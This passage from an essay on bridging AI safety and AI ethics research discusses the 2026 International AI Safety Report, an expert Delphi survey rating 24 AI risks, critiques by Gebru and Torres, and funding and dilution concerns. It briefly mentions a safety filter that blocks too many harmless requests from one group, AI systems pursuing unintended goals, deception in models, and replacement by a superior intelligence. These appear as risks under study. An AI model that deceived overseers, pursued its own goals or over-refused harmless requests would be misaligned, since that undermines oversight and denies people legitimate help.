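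The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had contributors from both sides. Carina Prunkl was one of its two lead writers, Charlotte Stix and Atoosa Kasirzadeh were in the writing group, and Alondra Nelson was a senior adviser. All four have published proposals for bringing the fields closer. Yet it is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves the wider concerns to other assessments, such as one by a United Nations scientific panel.

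This division of labour may be sensible, and the report still covers fraud, fake intimate images and jobs. But the division shows that including people from both communities does not guarantee that a project will cover both kinds of harm.

Joint public statements have had a wider scope. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, manipulation of children and human rights violations. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, but left them to choose those things. The call could unite people with different fears partly because it avoided details they might disagree on. Stix and Maas warned about this kind of vagueness.

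### What 272 experts expect from mitigation

Experts who rank the risks differently may still agree that action would help. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers.

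For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming the world continues as usual and once assuming companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

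| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |

Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

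These figures are expert judgements, not measurements of what any mitigation achieved. Saeri and colleagues did not say which measures the pragmatic scenario included, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since some experts volunteered and each rated only risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

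The study also can't show synergy. Its scenario assumes an effort against AI's risks in general, so one measure could make discrimination less severe while an unrelated one did the same for weapons. To find out whether one measure helps with both, the researchers would have to ask how that specific measure affects each.

For nearly all the risks in the study, experts gave most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They agreed much less on which risks to prioritise. Weapons and cyberattacks, the risk most often listed among experts' top three concerns, appeared on only 27% of their lists. A coalition might therefore find it easier to agree on which institutions need stronger duties than on which harm to address first.

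### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AI safety

Some critics think that cooperation would make a harmful ideology respectable. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the pursuit of human-level AI grew out of a group of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, AI safety shares this outlook, and its focus on future extinction obscures the harm companies are doing now. A joint agenda might then keep the same outlook and add bias only as a minor topic.

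Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. An engineer can test a bridge because it has a defined purpose and load, whereas nobody can list everything that a general-purpose AI might do. They would rather developers built systems for specific tasks.

One reply is that the origin of an idea does not determine whether a safeguard works. Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced hiring bias even though a funder with close ties to effective altruism helped pay for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that treating all safety researchers as committed longtermists is an oversimplification. These replies justify cooperation on a particular safeguard, but they leave open who decides which safeguards get money, and a funder's philosophy matters a great deal in that decision.

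The engineering argument is harder to dismiss, and many safety researchers accept part of it because they also doubt that tests can cover everything a powerful model might do. The two sides draw different conclusions, since much safety research is aimed at making general systems controllable, but both could support strict limits on using a general model for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

### Absorption and dilution

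Ethics researchers have reason to fear that their subject will be absorbed into "safety". In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research group Data & Society, responded to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include harm to individuals and communities. Others applauded the speech's attention to current harms, but Chen objected that it still based policy on "safe AI".

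The meaning of "safety" can narrow again after everyone has adopted the word. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, which treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety, with SB 1047, a California bill mainly about catastrophic harm that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Britain's AI Safety Institute promised to study bias and later dropped the subject.

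*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a broad definition of safety that includes every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, with each effort judged on its merits. Work on bias and privacy would then have an equal claim to be called safety work, but whoever controls the budget would not have to fund it. Ethics researchers who join a shared institution would be better protected with a guaranteed share of its money and seats on the panels that choose its projects.

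Bo and colleagues describe a related danger that they call "human-washing", in which researchers include human participants only to make a study look valid. A safety team could likewise add one easy fairness test to its report and claim to have covered ethics.

Safety researchers may fear that if every harm counts equally as a safety problem, an institute could spend its time on the thousands of complaints that arrive each week and never prepare for an event that has not happened yet. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Häggström quotes, considers replacement by a superior intelligence a more serious threat than discrimination, though he says discrimination also needs urgent attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging might dilute governance in some settings.

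Separate budgets would protect both the work on AI catastrophe and the work on present harms. A team that tests models for weapons knowledge doesn't have to take on hiring audits, but it could share its findings when one of its filters blocks too many harmless requests from one group.

### What separation is good for

Two separate communities can catch mistakes that everyone in a single large community would make. Ethics researchers had less reason than AI companies to trust a model's average score, which helped them discover errors concentrated among darker-skinned women. Safety researchers looked for deception in models when most of their colleagues considered the idea far-fetched. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think even confrontation can be productive, because it exposes assumptions and makes people explain whose evidence counts.

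The main proposals for a shared agenda do not require the communities working on AI catastrophe and on present harms to merge. Stix and Maas do not want a merger and regard diversity as good for science. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh confine their case to shared problems, and doubt that uniting the communities or their philosophies is always possible or desirable. Most of the 3,373 disengaged papers could stay as they are. Collaboration matters most when one community designs a safeguard whose side effects the other knows how to measure.

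Such collaboration can be expensive. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, while another said a purely computational paper could cost under $1,000. Researchers could map many conflicts between safeguards cheaply with automated tests, but they would need funding for studies with real people to learn how those conflicts affect patients, job applicants or people in distress.
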